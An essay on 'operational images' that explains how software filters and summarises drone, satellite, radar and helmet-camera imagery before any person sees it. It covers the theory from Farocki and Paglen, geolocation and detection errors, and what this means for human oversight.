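# Images Made for Machines: How Drone, Satellite and Helmet-Camera Data Is Read Without People, and What Human Oversight Can Do

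## Images made for machines: the idea and the basic terms

Drones, satellites, and cameras on helmets and uniforms record far more than people have time to watch, so software does much of the first reading. It picks out vehicles, people or damage, ranks what it finds and forwards some of it to a soldier, a police officer or an analyst, while the rest may never be seen by anyone. Film and media scholars use the term "operational image" for an image used to carry out a task, such as steering a missile or tracking a car, rather than to show a viewer what it depicts. The German filmmaker Harun Farocki (1944–2014) introduced the term in the early 2000s with weapons and factories in mind. Later writers have extended it to licence-plate readers, phone snapshots and photographs of stars.

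### A frame that nobody looks at

The Crazyflie 2.1 is a drone 10 centimetres across that weighs 27 grams. *BlankSkip* (Marra, Motetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network (a program that learns from labelled examples) that finds bottles and tin cans in images from the drone's greyscale camera. Running the whole network on every frame is slow on such a small processor, and many frames of an exploration flight show nothing of interest. So partway through the calculation, a side branch estimates the probability that the frame is empty. If the estimate reaches a preset level, the calculation stops, the output is an empty list, and the drone goes on to the next frame. In one test the network stopped early on 39.8% of the images. The researchers had included a similar share of empty images in the test (183 of 462), so this figure mostly reflects how the test was put together,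 not how often the network would stop early on a real flight.

If the network skips a frame in flight, nobody reads it. Designers decide separately whether a copy stays on a memory chip or the next frame overwrites it, and the task continues the same way in either case.

When the calculation runs to the end, it produces detections. A detection is a report by the software that an object of a named class, here a bottle or a tin can, lies at a given place in the image, usually marked by a rectangle. The model gives each detection a confidence score, commonly a number between 0 and 1. Somebody picks a threshold, and the software drops every detection that scores below it. The skip rule also uses a threshold, but applies it to a score for the whole frame. Marra and colleagues allow this threshold to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and at a high setting the network skips only frames with a very high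 score for emptiness.

A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested software that looks for missing people in aerial photographs of mountains. They set the threshold of a standard detector so that it would raise one false alarm per photograph at one location. At other locations, the same threshold produced up to 3.08 false alarms per photograph, so the same score did not mean the same thing everywhere.

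Detection software can report an object that is not there, such as a rock taken for a tin can (a false positive), or miss one that is (a false negative). Engineers turn counts of both errors into rates. Lowering the threshold lets the software detect more real cans, but it also mistakes more rocks for cans. The two errors are seldom equally serious. On the Crazyflie, running the full network on an empty frame wastes a little time, while skipping a frame with a bottle in it misses the bottle. Marra and colleagues reverse the labels because their side branch looks for empty frames, so a wrongly skipped frame counts as a false positive. The meaning of a published error figure therefore depends on what the software was looking for.

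The last three terms describe human involvement. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person can intervene, and out of the loop when no person has any part in it. The Crazyflie skips frames with humans out of the loop. If the drone had to send a picture of each suspected can and wait for approval before flying closer, a human would be in the loop for the approach but still out of it for the skipping. The terms are therefore unclear unless one says which step they refer to, since a person can approve every final action without having helped select what came up for approval.

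### From weapon cameras to invisible images

Weapons have carried cameras since the Second World War, but the pictures became famous in the Gulf War of 1990–1991, when television audiences watched footage from the viewpoint of laser-guided bombs. According to Hoel's survey of the scholarship, *Operative Images*, the outrage and sensation over that footage prompted Farocki's *Eye/Machine*, three video installations from 2001 to 2003 that collect material from missile guidance, factories and robotics laboratories. Scholars usually quote the definition in Farocki's essay *Phantom Images* (2004): such images "do not represent an object, but rather are part of an operation".

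Farocki was thinking of everyday images as well as those from missiles. Distelmeyer's *Which Operativity?* recounts a filmed conversation from the same period in which Farocki points at traffic-camera footage where software has put a square around each car in order to control the lights. He explains that these are images "that aren't there to report anything". He took the word from the French critic Roland Barthes, whose woodcutter "speaks the tree" instead of speaking about it, because he is about to cut it down. In *Harun Farocki and the Work of Images*, Holert (2026) finds the same interest as early as 1970, when Farocki and Hartmut Bitomsky were working out what film does besides entertain and inform. He also finds it in Farocki's lasting preference for motion studies, survey photographs and other pictures made for a practical purpose. Farocki also noticed that hardly anyone keeps such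 pictures, and wrote that the tapes "are erased and are used again".

The American artist Trevor Paglen took the idea further. Writing for e-flux in 2014, he recalled his confusion on first seeing the squiggling arrows and floating green boxes in the third part of *Eye/Machine*. He later concluded that they were there for the audience. A computer can work out a trajectory without drawing it, so Farocki had shown operational images that software had converted for human eyes. The film scholar Volker Pantenburg, whom Hoel quotes, makes the same point: "The computer does not need the image." On this view, the picture is one possible display of data that could take other forms. Paglen is best known in this field for stating, in *Invisible Images* (2016), that the "overwhelming majority of images are now made by machines for other machines". In 2026 he told Dazed that this was a fundamentally new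 kind of image, "natively invisible to humans".

How new such images are depends on where one starts. Parikka (2023), in *Operational Images*, begins in the Andes around 1890, where Harvard College Observatory had set up a station to photograph the southern sky. Its staff shipped the glass plates to Massachusetts, where Henrietta Swan Leavitt stacked plates from different nights to find stars whose brightness had changed. Her 1908 paper listed 1,777 of them. Parikka argues that photography was already a way of measuring and that the digital camera inherited that use. Parikka calls the present stage "invisual", meaning that images work as data whether or not anyone views them. The book also warns that data can be effective whether or not it is correct, which applies to every system that acts on images.

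Leavitt's plates were operational images, and she studied them closely. Her work shows that being used as data and going unseen by people are separate properties of an image. Paglen's version of the idea tends to treat them as one.

### How well the idea holds up

The London Review of Books' *Trevor Paglen* takes the claim about the overwhelming majority as a premise, and Aesthetica's *Trevor Paglen* quotes it, as "the vast majority", from the opening pages of Paglen's 2026 book *How to See Like a Machine*. But the claim is an assertion, and the 2016 essay gives no count to support it. The evidence in the 2014 piece is about six months of research, during which scores of calls and emails to laboratories and companies persuaded Paglen that they rarely make versions people can view.

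The claim could easily be true but uninformative, because it depends so much on what counts as an image. Aesthetica includes the five billion photographs that people take on smartphones every day. One camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day, so fewer than 2,000 such cameras produce as many images as all those phones. If every video frame counts, fixed cameras produce far more images than phones, but that doesn't show whether anyone watches the video. If phone pictures count as made for machines because software scans them after upload, the claim becomes true almost by definition. The interesting number is how many images are read by software and never seen by a person, and Paglen's sentence doesn't give it.

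People are also more involved than his "humans rarely in the loop" suggests. Somebody had to mark the bottles and cans in the photographs used to train the Crazyflie's network, and the researchers chose how heavily the training should penalise a missed frame relative to a wasted calculation. Parikka points to the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, who label pictures for other people's networks. Such choices continue after launch. *DynaFilter* (2026) describes a filter for satellites whose radio links carry very little data. The ground side sets the object categories and minimum confidence that determine what the satellite sends down, and changes them as the mission changes. Distelmeyer concludes that no such operation is purely automatic, because it always involves human interests, selections and responsibilities.

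A drone often makes images for people and for machines at the same time. Skydio's *Drone as First Responder Explained*, a manufacturer's account of the drones it sells to police and fire services, describes a main camera that sends live video to officers on their way to an emergency and records footage for the agency's evidence store. Smaller cameras on the same aircraft feed the navigation software.

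Hoel finds the literature inconsistent on this point, because it describes operational images both as tools that people build for human purposes and as images no longer tied to human intentions at all. Farocki was reluctant to leave people out completely, and said of his own term that "it's all very limited". Hoel sees this hesitation in the title *Eye/Machine*, where the slash could mark either a split between eye and machine or a merger of the two.

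The idea holds up against these objections if it is stated more modestly than Paglen states it. An operational image differs from other images in its purpose and its default reader. Skydio's drones have navigation cameras so that software can steer them. An engineer may look at a frame to find out why a drone hit a branch, but the drone can fly without anyone looking at the images. A holiday photograph is still a picture for friends even after a platform has scanned it. Art in America (2026), reviewing Paglen's book, describes his position in similarly mild terms, saying that the machine layer adds to the older habit of interpreting pictures and does not replace it.

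The modest version has a drawback, because a default belongs to a way of working and can change while the file stays the same. Paglen's best argument is relevant here. Software can read a digital photograph from the moment it exists, whereas people can see it only when a program puts it on a screen. A police department that buys search software for its old video has changed who reads the video first without altering a frame. An image can also have several readers in turn. In Ukraine, drone footage first guides an attack and later earns points for the unit that flew the drone. Knowing that an image is labeled "operational" therefore reveals rather little about how it is used, and anyone who wants to know whether a person could have caught a mistake needs to find out what actually reached that person.

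### What reaches a person

Sometimes no person sees the image, as with the frames that the Crazyflie skips or the output of a navigation camera. Nobody can then correct a reading as it happens. People can check the software only before the flight, by testing it on images whose contents they know, or after the flight, if a recording survives and someone has a reason to open it.

In other systems a person sees only the machine's summary. *Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* (2025) describes a drone that flies over solar farms and looks for faulty panels. Instead of streaming video, it sends a short structured text message for each defect, which cuts the traffic from megabytes per second to kilobytes per alert. The message includes links to pictures for anyone who wants to verify it. These links help people identify false positives, but not missed defects, because a missed defect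 produces no message. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, flew a drone over a car park where they had staged events for its software to report. In the final version of their test, the software reported one of the seven events and raised no false alarms. For the other six, an operator would have received only the routine signal that the radio was still working, which the drone also sends when the car park is empty.

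Summaries can still serve people well. An earlier forest-search drone, which Venkat and Anjali discuss in their paper on person detection, also sent only its results over the link. It found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments and raised one false alert on its predefined paths. It used thermal images and flew at about 35 metres, at walking pace or slower, over people who kept still. A summary's usefulness depends on conditions like these, which the message may not include.

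In the third situation, as in *Eye/Machine*, a person sees the image with the machine's marks on it. This comes closest to what most people would call oversight, since the viewer can compare each box with its contents and disagree. Venkat and Anjali print such a frame from their search footage, taken at about 117 metres. A green box surrounds a walker in red, whom the software had ranked first, and 15 amber boxes, which a viewer could dismiss one by one, surround the places that scored next highest.

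In the same footage, the marks were little help in finding a person who kept still in ordinary earth-toned clothes. Whether the person was lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under the canopy, the best detector included them among its 16 highest-scoring places in at most 7.5% of the samples from 60 metres up. A viewer shown boxes around those 16 places would nearly always have seen none around the person. The person would still have been in the picture, a few pixels wide, for anyone who searched the unmarked part of the frame.

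## How drones, satellites and helmet cameras turn a scene into data

The optics determine how many pixels a person takes up in an image. A lens spreads the scene over a grid of detectors, and each detector produces a single number for all the light that falls on it. Software can later discard more detail or guess at what is missing, but it cannot recover what the detectors never measured. The image also needs metadata, which records when the camera took it, from where and at what angle. For many military uses the metadata matters as much as the image, because sending a patrol or a missile requires a location.

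### Drones: video with coordinates attached

A surveillance drone typically carries a colour camera and a thermal one. In most colour cameras, each detector sits under a red, green or blue filter, and a processor estimates the other two colours from neighbouring detectors. Thermal cameras measure the infrared radiation that objects give off. They work in complete darkness and pick out a warm body on cold ground, but they do not record colour or printed markings, and ordinary window glass blocks the infrared they measure. Around dawn and dusk, when a vehicle and the ground beside it reach the same temperature, the vehicle can fade from the picture. The display usually scales the temperatures in view from black to white, so a man who looks white in one shot may turn grey when a hot engine enters the frame.

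Then the drone has to send all this to the ground. Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second. MITRE, a non-profit that does engineering for the US government, describes an early drone flight that sent standardised video and metadata over a link of 10.71 megabits per second. High-definition video would have to be compressed about 140-fold to fit on that link.

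Drones compress video with the same methods as film streaming services. A test form from JITC (2023), the US military's interoperability test command, names two of them, AVC and HEVC. The encoder stores an occasional complete frame. It describes the frames in between as blocks shifted from neighbouring frames, adds corrections, and rounds the corrections off. This degrades faint, small details most, since film audiences rarely miss them. A distant person lying in grass is such a detail, and once the encoder has smoothed the person away, neither an analyst nor a detector on the ground can recover them. Software on the drone can work on the frames before compression, so it may have better data than anyone who later checks its findings.

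The metadata travels in the same stream as the video. NATO's standard STANAG 4609 covers both, so that one country's equipment can read another's drone feed, according to ImpleoTV (2025), a company that sells software for such streams. Each item of metadata consists of a key that identifies it, its length and its value. The usual list of items for drones, ST 0601, comes from the Motion Imagery Standards Board, the US body that writes these rules for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NATO. Software documentation from West Ridge Systems lists items for the camera's field of view, the coordinates of the frame's centre and corners, the number of navigation satellites in view, and whether ice has formed on the aircraft. Other items cover weapons fired and moving targets that software has detected (ImpleoTV, 2025), and a "record of command" from the ground station (West Ridge Systems).

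Esri, which makes mapping software, publishes a sample record from September 2012. The aircraft was near Cheyenne, Wyoming, with its nose pointing north-north-west. One can work out from the corner coordinates that the camera was pointing to the left, at a patch of ground about 2 kilometres away and roughly 125 by 110 metres. If the video was 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covered about 10 centimetres. The record gives the camera's latitude in degrees to eight decimal places, the last of which represents about a millimetre. No drone measures its position that precisely, and the extra digits come from the way the format stores numbers.

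To locate what the camera is pointing at, software starts from the aircraft's position, follows a line in the camera's direction and calculates where the line meets the ground. The accuracy of the location depends mostly on how accurately the camera's angle is measured, and the same error in the angle matters more at longer distances. An error of 1 milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, shifts the location by 5 metres at a distance of 5 kilometres.

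That is the shift across the line of sight. The shift along it is larger, because the line meets the ground at a slant. If the drone is 1.5 kilometres up and 5 kilometres from the target, the same milliradian error moves the point about 17 metres nearer or farther (5 metres divided by 0.3, the ratio of height to distance). A 10-metre error in the software's terrain height adds as much as 32 metres more. If the camera pans at 10 degrees a second and the metadata lags the picture by a tenth of a second, the location at 5 kilometres is off by almost 90 metres. Where houses stand 15 metres apart, a 5-metre error probably still leaves the point on the right house, but a 17-metre error can easily put it on a neighbour's.

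ST 0601 has fields for an estimate of the target's location error, but a packet can be valid without them. According to ImpleoTV's *UAS LDS Packet example*, each packet must contain a time stamp and a checksum, and may contain any combination of the other items. A buyer can require more, but a receiver may still get coordinates to the millimetre with no indication of how far off they are. The checksum only shows that the numbers arrived as the drone sent them, not how accurate they are.

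The format handles later corrections better. When a processing step improves on the recorded position of the camera, it can add the new value and keep the old one, as ImpleoTV describes, so an investigator could compare the two. This only works if somebody saved the metadata. Re-encoding a clip for a briefing slide can easily strip it out, leaving no reliable way to tell which place the video shows. An archive of such clips is also hard to search, since metadata is "key to searching for relevant video data", according to the older explainer *Standards for Motion*.

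### Satellites: half a metre to a pixel

The size of a pixel on the ground follows from simple geometry:

ground pixel size = altitude × detector pitch ÷ focal length

The detector pitch is the spacing between neighbouring detectors, and the focal length measures how strongly the telescope magnifies. For a satellite at 500 kilometres with detectors 8 micrometres apart and a focal length of 8 metres, each pixel covers a square of ground 0.5 metres wide. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide then covers about 9 by 4 pixels. A standing person, about half a metre across the shoulders from above, covers about one pixel.

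One pixel is hardly evidence of a person, because its value is an average over everything in that half-metre square, and a bush or an oil drum could produce the same number. The shadow is often more informative. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a person of average height casts a shadow about 3 metres long, or six pixels. By the same formula, a drone camera with 4-micrometre detectors and a 100-millimetre lens, flying at 1 kilometre, covers 4 centimetres of ground with each pixel, so a person's shoulders span about 12 pixels.

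Packing the detectors closer together helps only up to a point, because light spreads slightly as it passes through any opening. Capturing half-metre detail from 500 kilometres requires a mirror about 0.7 metres across, however fine the detectors are. Tilting the satellite to photograph something off to the side also reduces detail. At 30 degrees of tilt, the half-metre pixel grows to about 0.6 by 0.7 metres. A pointing error of one milliradian, which put the drone's coordinates off by 5 metres, would put a satellite's off by 500 metres. To locate objects within 5 metres, the satellite's operators therefore have to know the camera's angle about a hundred times more precisely.

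Satellites make up for some of this with extra bands, each of which measures one range of wavelengths. According to Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors*, the WorldView-3 satellite has 29 bands, including one broad greyscale band, eight that run from visible light into the near infrared, and eight in the short-wave infrared. The greyscale band collects the most light, so it can have the smallest pixels, while the pixels of colour bands are commonly about four times as wide. A sharp colour picture from a satellite is usually computed by blending the greyscale and colour bands, so a small car's colour in it may be partly the colour of the road.

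Thermal bands add information that a sharper photograph could not. Scott Herman of the satellite company Maxar told Photonics Focus that an ordinary image might show that a plant has eight blast furnaces, while a thermal image might show that three of them are running.

Satellite image files come with the time, the satellite's position, the viewing and sun angles, and a formula that converts each pixel into a latitude and longitude. They rarely show a place continuously. A drone can record a house for hours, while many imaging satellites pass over a given place about once a day. The company BlackSky advertises up to 15 pictures of one spot between dawn and dusk, which still leaves most of an hour between pictures. Some satellites also process images on board and send down only part of what they collect.

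### Radar: echoes that need a computer

Visible light and infrared give an image directly, as the Motion Imagery Standards Board explains in its definitions, but data from synthetic aperture radar (SAR) must be converted into one. The conversion is long and causes most of the oddities in radar pictures.

A SAR satellite sends microwave pulses down and to one side and records the echoes. It works at night and in bad weather because it provides its own illumination and the pulses pass through cloud. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. With pulses that span a 300-megahertz range of frequencies, a computer can separate two objects whose distances from the satellite differ by half a metre.

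Direction is harder to measure than distance. A 3-metre antenna using a 3-centimetre wavelength produces a beam about 6 kilometres wide on ground 600 kilometres away. Everything in the beam at the same distance from the antenna returns in a single mixed echo.

The satellite's movement solves the problem. Each point on the ground stays in the beam for most of a second, long enough for roughly 4,000 pulses. During that time its distance from the satellite shrinks and then grows by tiny amounts, which change the phase of the echo (the point in its cycle that the wave has reached when it returns). The raw recording looks like static. To turn it into an image, a computer takes one small cell of ground, works out how the phase should have changed for an object there, reverses that change and adds up the 4,000 echoes. Echoes from the cell reinforce one another, and echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel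 out. Repeating this for every cell (real systems use faster methods with the same result) gives detail of about 1.5 metres, which would otherwise require an antenna kilometres long.

The resulting picture resembles a grainy black-and-white photograph, but its brightness shows how strongly something reflects microwaves back to the satellite. Metal corners look bright and calm water looks black. Tall buildings seem to lean towards the satellite because their roofs are nearer to it than their foundations. The computer also calculates positions as if everything on the ground were still, so moving objects appear in the wrong place. If a truck approaches the satellite at 10 metres per second, the computer draws it about 800 metres from its true position, which can put it in a field far from the road.

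Drones can also carry this type of radar, and the U.S. Army lists it with optical and infrared imagery among the data its drone interfaces handle. Whichever craft carries the radar, the user of the finished picture depends on the processing. Checking an odd shape in a radar picture may require the original echoes and someone who can reprocess them, whereas a person can check one in a photograph by looking more closely.

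### Helmets: a display with cameras attached

A police body camera mainly stores video for later use. The headsets the US Army wants are mainly displays, with cameras that feed the display and track the wearer's head.

The wearer's display must combine data from several sources. A low-light sensor amplifies faint light, and a thermal sensor adds warm objects. Motion sensors and cameras track the direction of the head. Shared map markers come from software such as the Android Tactical Assault Kit (ATAK), which soldiers already use on phones worn on the chest. To place a marker in the wearer's view, the computer subtracts the wearer's position from the marker's position, rotates the result to match the head's direction, and draws a symbol at the corresponding spot on the display.

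Each step can introduce small errors. An error of 1 degree in the head's direction shifts a symbol by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, and by almost 9 metres at 500. If the headset's estimate of its position is off by 5 metres, a marker 50 metres away can be nearly 6 degrees out of place. When the wearer's head turns at 100 degrees a second, a lag of a twentieth of a second shifts every symbol by 5 degrees. In DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025), Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, blames this sort of mismatch between the eye and the inner ear for the nausea that headsets cause.

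The markers carry over errors made elsewhere. On the early drone flight, MITRE's engineers also wrote software that converted the video stream's metadata into Cursor on Target messages, short standard reports of what is where and when. Displays on the ground, including Google Earth, could then plot them. ATAK uses the same message format, so a location that a drone crew got wrong by 17 metres can reach a soldier as a crisp symbol on the wrong doorway, without the video that might have revealed the mistake. The format has room for an error estimate and an expiry time, but the display's designer decides whether the wearer sees a wide, fading circle or a sharp red dot.

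Luckey says troops want to see all the "bad guys that somebody has located", along with friendly soldiers, routes, and safe and unsafe zones. Anduril's answer is EagleEye, a family of headsets it showed in October 2025. According to Army Recognition's *AUSA 2025*, the designs range from glasses to a closed helmet. The system has sensors to the sides and rear, a detector for radio emissions, and a chest plate for the computer, battery and radio. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Brings AI-Powered Display to New EagleEye Army Helmets*, it can pin live video to the terrain and show which floor of a building teammates are on.

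A soldier wearing clear glasses can compare a symbol with the actual doorway behind it. A closed helmet shows the whole scene on internal screens, so the soldier can compare the symbol only with the camera's picture of the doorway.

As of early December 2026 the Army has not issued any of these headsets for regular use. Its first attempt, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), began in 2018 with Microsoft as the main contractor. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a June report by the US government's audit office (GAO), estimated the cost at $1.8 billion and reported that the programme had yet to deliver a usable capability. Almost 10,000 headsets are going into storage. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than the equipment they already had, according to a later GAO assessment quoted in Army Times (2026). The third version, 1.2, still performed poorly in low light,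 a serious fault in a night-vision device. The Army is using about 400 of these to help shape the successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, and Defence Industry Europe describes them as stand-ins for the new headset in tests.

The successor has three suppliers. In 2025, the Army awarded contracts worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to the startup Rivet. The third supplier is Twenty-Six Defense, formerly the American arm of the Israeli company Elbit.

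Anduril is the most open about its progress. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) describes its first design, which combines display glasses with a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors that folds down over them after dark. Army Rangers tried it in early August. The company has built a number in the low hundreds and still owns them all. Anduril manager Quay Barnett said the design was not "the right solution for nighttime use". The next version places digital screens close to the eyes, and Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that its horizontal field of view is almost 70 percent wider. Anduril is to deliver 170 prototypes of this version, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027. The Army may not choose a design for production until fiscal year 2028.

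Rivet's chief executive said the company has delivered its first 70 prototypes (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Twenty-Six Defense presented a headset called Primex in October. The company bases its case for Primex on technology already in the field, and it also makes the AN/PSQ-44, a night-vision goggle with some augmented reality (Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*). Upgrading existing goggles may be the quicker route. Munoz, in *Special Report*, describes a plan to connect a similar goggle from L3Harris to Anduril's Lattice network for an Army exercise in the summer of 2026.

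The data that leaves the helmet depends heavily on the radio. Frag Out Magazine's *Kägwerks & Anduril Deliver Next-Generation Soldier Borne Mission Command* describes a body-worn computer with a radio that forms a network with those of other soldiers nearby. EX2 reports that Anduril wants to make each soldier "a connected node on the battlefield". The system must at least send the wearer's position and any markers the wearer places, or teammates' displays could not show them. A position report takes a few hundred bytes, while good video takes megabits per second. On the weak and interrupted links that Army Recognition expects, the reports will often get through when the video does not. A commander may then have an accurate map of symbols but no view of what the soldiers are looking at. An opponent with a radio detector like EagleEye's could also use the transmissions to find the wearer.

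### Why software and people need different data

On 23 February 2022, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert in California, was studying radar images of the Russian side of the border with Ukraine. Armoured vehicles near Belgorod had left their parking areas and lined up along a road. Lewis recalled to Photonics Focus that his group told several reporters to expect an invasion within 24 to 48 hours, but the reporters thought the image looked blurry and could not use it. The group then found a traffic jam at the same place on Google Maps, at about 3:30 a.m. local time. The invasion began within hours.

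A trained reader could use the radar data, but it was nearly worthless to anyone else. Software widens this gap because it can use measurements that have no natural appearance. An analyst viewing a WorldView-3 image can see only three bands, or three combinations of bands, at a time, because a screen mixes three colours. A program can compare all 29 bands at every pixel. That can separate green paint from leaves, which look alike to the eye but reflect near-infrared light very differently. Satellites with hundreds of narrow bands allow finer distinctions, and Lewis gives the example of recognising a probable uranium mine by the minerals around it.

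The phase of a single radar image looks like random speckle when displayed as a picture. But if the satellite takes a second image from nearly the same point in its orbit, software can subtract one set of phases from the other to measure how the ground has moved. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, ground that has sunk by 1.5 centimetres shifts the phase by one full cycle, so software can measure much smaller movements, which a person could not see in either picture.

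Software also benefits from images taken the same way each time. Ollie Ballinger of University College London maps war damage in Ukraine and Gaza using free radar images from the European satellite Sentinel-1, with pixels about 10 metres wide. His method compares images from months of war with a year of images from before it, and detects the change in how a site scatters the radar signal when a building becomes rubble. Ballinger calls satellite images "a dream case" for such methods because the satellite passes at the same time of day and views each place from the same angle. A person would find a hundred of these nearly identical grey images very dull to look through.

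Frame rate can affect human viewers and software differently. A car at 20 metres per second moves about 70 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second, and 20 metres at one frame a second. On a quiet road, a person can easily follow the car at the slower rate. In traffic, software that matches each car to the nearest one in the next frame may confuse two cars and follow the wrong one. Very high frame rates help a drone's navigation software measure the drone's motion, though a viewer would hardly notice the difference.

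Many pictures are easier for people to interpret than for software. One of Lewis's colleagues had found a TikTok video of the same Russian vehicles. A person can recognise military vehicles in a shaky phone video, but a detector trained on overhead images may fail completely. Sharpening a picture or increasing its contrast makes it easier for people to read but also changes the pixel values, so a detector trained on unaltered images can do worse.

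The standard measures of image quality are based on what people can see. US intelligence analysts use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 9 and defines each level by what a trained analyst can make out. At level 6 in visible light, for example, an analyst can identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck. Halving the pixel size raises a picture's rating by about one level, other things being equal. The JITC form includes a metadata set for interpretability and quality, so a video can carry such a rating. The rating is a poor guide to how well software will read the same frames, because that depends largely on how closely they resemble the software's training images. A single Sentinel-1 image would rate near the bottom of such a scale, yet Ballinger's software finds destroyed buildings in a series of them.

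## How images are discarded or reported on before anyone looks

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the American military and government, says it receives more data than human analysts can process. Its deputy director, Brett Markham (2026), told Congress in March that the agency has over 15,000 staff and that one of its web services delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025, or nearly 90 per employee per working day. This ratio is only a rough guide to the workload, because the service has more than 400,000 users, and the total may count an image each time someone downloads it and excludes classified images.

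Detections may be a better guide. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, spoke of "the millions of detects we get a day". If there were two million a day, and 3,000 people spent a full eight-hour shift just checking them, each person would have about 43 seconds per detection and no time to look for anything the software had missed.

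Drone video takes even more watching, since a single camera running around the clock needs a viewer for three eight-hour shifts a day. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* traces the Pentagon's use of image-recognition software to military intelligence having too few people for its drone video, satellite photographs and intercepted recordings. To address the shortage, the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, in which software makes a first pass and helps people prioritise.

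The objects are also tiny. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a 2024 public interview, Whitworth says that analysts look for things that fill "two one hundred thousandths of a percent" of the field of view, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. In a billion-pixel image, that is 200 pixels, or roughly one large lorry in 250 square kilometres if each pixel is half a metre wide. The supply of images also keeps growing. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites in recent years and expects such growth to exceed what human operators can manage (NRO, 2026).

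Software sorts the images. It may reject spoiled ones, compare the rest with earlier images, look for objects, rank what it finds and point another sensor at it. The remaining images are stored or deleted. Few systems do all of this, and the order varies.

### Clouds, and pictures that a satellite never takes

Clouds block the view of optical satellites as much as two-thirds of the time, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). A satellite can estimate how cloudy each image is and discard those that are too cloudy before they take up capacity on the radio link. The European Space Agency tried this on Φ-Sat-1, the first satellite to demonstrate AI on board. Its cloud detector, CloudScout, detects clouds with 92% accuracy and can discard cloudy pixels, according to *Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral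 Imaging* (2025).

An accuracy figure of that kind combines two very different mistakes. Software that misreads 8 million pixels out of 100 million is 92% accurate whether those pixels were all cloud that it kept, which wastes some bandwidth, or all clear ground that it threw away.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested another approach in July 2025, called Dynamic Targeting, in which the satellite checks for clouds before it takes the main picture. The test used CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite the size of a briefcase. It has one camera, with pixels about 5 metres wide, and orbits at 500 kilometres. The slides in Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, set out the steps:

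1. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground that it will pass over 60 to 90 seconds later.
2. A neural network marks the clouds in this preview while the satellite tilts back.
3. The software adds up the cloud in each strip of ground that the camera could cover, and picks the clearest strip.
4. It looks up the sideways tilt needed for that strip in a table that engineers computed beforehand. The table allows for the Earth's rotation, which near the equator can carry the target more than 40 kilometres sideways in 90 seconds.
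5. The satellite takes its picture.

If the whole scene is cloudy, the satellite can cancel the picture and save the storage for another target. No person takes part at any point. Cancelling saves more than discarding a finished picture, because the satellite uses no time or energy taking it. But it also leaves less to check afterwards. If the network misclassifies a snowfield as cloud, the only possible record is a preview taken at an angle, which survives only if somebody arranged to keep it.

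### What a satellite sends down

Once an image has passed the quality check, a detector can look for objects in it. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) lists three things a satellite could then transmit: only the detected boxes, small crops around the ships, or the whole scene with the background compressed more heavily.

How much people on the ground can check depends on what they receive. They can't check a list of bounding boxes without another source. Image crops let them reject a wave that the detector mistook for a ship. To find a ship that the detector missed, they need the whole scene, but the ship will be in the background, which is the most heavily compressed part.

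CogniSAT-6 has also flown a system that sends only detections to the ground. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026) describe it in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*. The team comes mostly from Ubotica, which supplied the satellite's AI hardware. On the first pass over a port, software outlines the ships, works out their positions and sizes, stores these on board and sends them all down through a relay satellite. On a later pass, it detects ships again and tries to match each one with a ship from the earlier pass. It treats matched ships as having stayed put and reports only the unmatched ones. Comparing lists of ships this way cuts the data from gigabytes to kilobytes.

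To pair the ships, the software calculates a mismatch for every possible pair:

mismatch = distance ÷ largest allowed distance + length difference ÷ allowed length difference + width difference ÷ allowed width difference

Suppose the limits, invented here for illustration, are 500 metres for distance and 20% of the average for each dimension. Two detections lie 100 metres apart, one measuring 200 by 30 metres and the other 190 by 32. Their mismatch is 0.20 for distance, 0.26 for length and 0.32 for width, or 0.78 in total. The software chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total mismatch. It then works out the general shift between the two images, drops any pair that doesn't fit that shift, and checks the sizes again.

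This calculation does not identify individual ships. If a tanker leaves its anchorage and another of the same size takes its place before the next pass, the software will probably pair them and report nothing. A ship that the detector missed on the first pass and found on the second will look like a new arrival.

Castro Traba and colleagues report recall and precision above 0.8, meaning that the system made more than 80% of the matches it should have, and more than 80% of its matches were right. A wrong match matters because it suppresses a report. The evidence is also limited. The abstract mentions 11 scenarios in orbit, but the methods section lists three pairs of images in orbit and seven on the ground. The team used the position signals that ships broadcast as reference data. The paper also presents the system as a way to track "dark" vessels, which switch those signals off. Because these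 vessels are missing from the reference data, the test can't show how reliably the software handles them.

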